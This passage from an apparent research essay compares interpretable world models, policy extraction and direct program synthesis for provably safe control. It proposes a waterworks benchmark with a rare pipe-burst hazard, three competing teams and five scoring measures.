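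| Grid worlds | Agents write programs that fit recorded play, without a rulebook | Codex wrote policies that always succeed in four puzzles. Researchers have explained part of a Sokoban network | Extracting a whole policy from a network and proving it safe |
| Continuous control | Short equations fit simple systems, but contact with walls or the ground is harder | Tiny trees balance a pole. Copies for running robots are large or lose performance | Both routes on one robot with the same budget |
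| Factory scheduling | Exact, because it is part of the problem | Short programs beat a similar network but usually lose to a planner | One program for many different days |
| Settings with people | Models can list what people might do. ARIA's supply-chain library is the nearest large attempt | One trading rule, profitable only without transaction costs | Almost everything, including any proof about outcomes for people |

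The contrast between the top and bottom rows partly reflects where researchers have looked. Board games and grid worlds have perfect simulators, which make experiments easy to run. Hospitals have no such simulators, so the lack of results there is only weak evidence that an interpretable world model or policy is impossible to obtain.

The cells also describe different kinds of success. The Nim policy comes with a proof, Codex's puzzle policies passed 100 test episodes each, and the Sokoban work is a partial explanation. MIPS, which turns small trained networks into programs, fits none of the rows because its tasks are mostly arithmetic.

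### A fairer test

A fair comparison of the routes needs a newly invented domain that language models can't have seen in training. It should be small enough for the examiners to know the right answer, and it should contain a rare danger that matters.

A simulated waterworks would suit this comparison. It has three tanks with 20 possible levels each, four valves that are open or closed, and five levels of demand that change at random, for a total of 20³ × 2⁴ × 5 = 640,000 states. A pipe bursts if two particular valves are open while one tank is nearly full. The examiners set the parameters so that random operation hardly ever causes a burst, but an agent that tries to keep the tanks full often comes close to causing one.

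Under the specification, the chance of a burst, an overflow or an empty tank over 1,000 steps must be at most one in a thousand. The examiners have the true rules, so if a policy depends only on the current state, they can calculate its exact chance of failure by working backwards through the 1,000 steps. This takes about three billion small calculations and perhaps a few minutes.

The examiners also train a neural network to run the waterworks well. Three teams then get the same manual, the same recordings (which include a few bursts), and the same budget, for example $300 of computing and 20 hours of expert time.

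1. The world-model team writes a readable model of the waterworks and tries to prove that the network is safe in it, blocking some of the network's actions if necessary.
2. The extraction team turns the network into a readable policy, by copying its behaviour, reading its weights or both.
3. The direct-synthesis team writes a readable policy without access to the network.

The specification is about outcomes, so the last two teams also need some model of the waterworks for their proofs. They can make it as small as their policy allows, but their results have to include the effort of building it, since that is the main effort in proving a policy safe. The resources used to train the network need a separate entry, because they matter only to someone who doesn't already have a trained network.

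The examiners would score each team on all five meanings of "easier".

| Meaning | What the examiners measure |
|---|---|
| Shorter | Length of everything a person has to read, rewritten as plain step-by-step Python |
| Cheaper | Money and hours spent before the first successful proof |
| More accurate | For a model, its error rate in the states that competent agents reach. For an extracted policy, how often it differs from the network in those states |
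| Better performance | Reward of the finished system under the true rules |
| Quicker to prove | Time the proof takes, and how the proved limit compares with the true chance of failure |

The last measure is the most important for safety, because only examiners who know the true rules can catch a proof that relies on a model without the burst pipe. They should run the test both with and without the burst in the manual, since language models seem much better at translating rules than at discovering rare ones. The extraction team might have an advantage when the manual omits the burst, because bursts occurred during the network's training and its policy may avoid the two valves for a reason that the recordings barely show.

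Adding the five scores would be a mistake, because users have different needs. A regulator who has to approve a network already in use can't choose direct synthesis, and a company building a new controller may not care whether its program resembles any network.

Each team should make at least ten independent attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' walking tasks, the largest difference that source code made was about 60 points of reward, but the results varied too much to establish it with three attempts. With ten attempts and the same variation, a difference of that size would be about 2.4 times its standard error.

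One objection is that the waterworks is too easy, because a verifier could check the network in each of the 640,000 states without anyone reading its policy. The examiners could answer this by adding tanks. Each new tank with its own valve multiplies the number of states by 40, so four more would give about 1.6 trillion, which is too many for routine checking. The examiners couldn't compute the exact answer either, but they would still have the true rules and could search for failures that a team's proof had ruled out.

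Another version could replace the random demand with volunteers who earn money by drawing water when it suits them. This would be a crude substitute for a hospital or a market, but it would add human behavior to both routes at low cost. The world-model team would have to decide what the volunteers might do, and the other teams would have to decide which of the volunteers' habits a policy can safely rely on.
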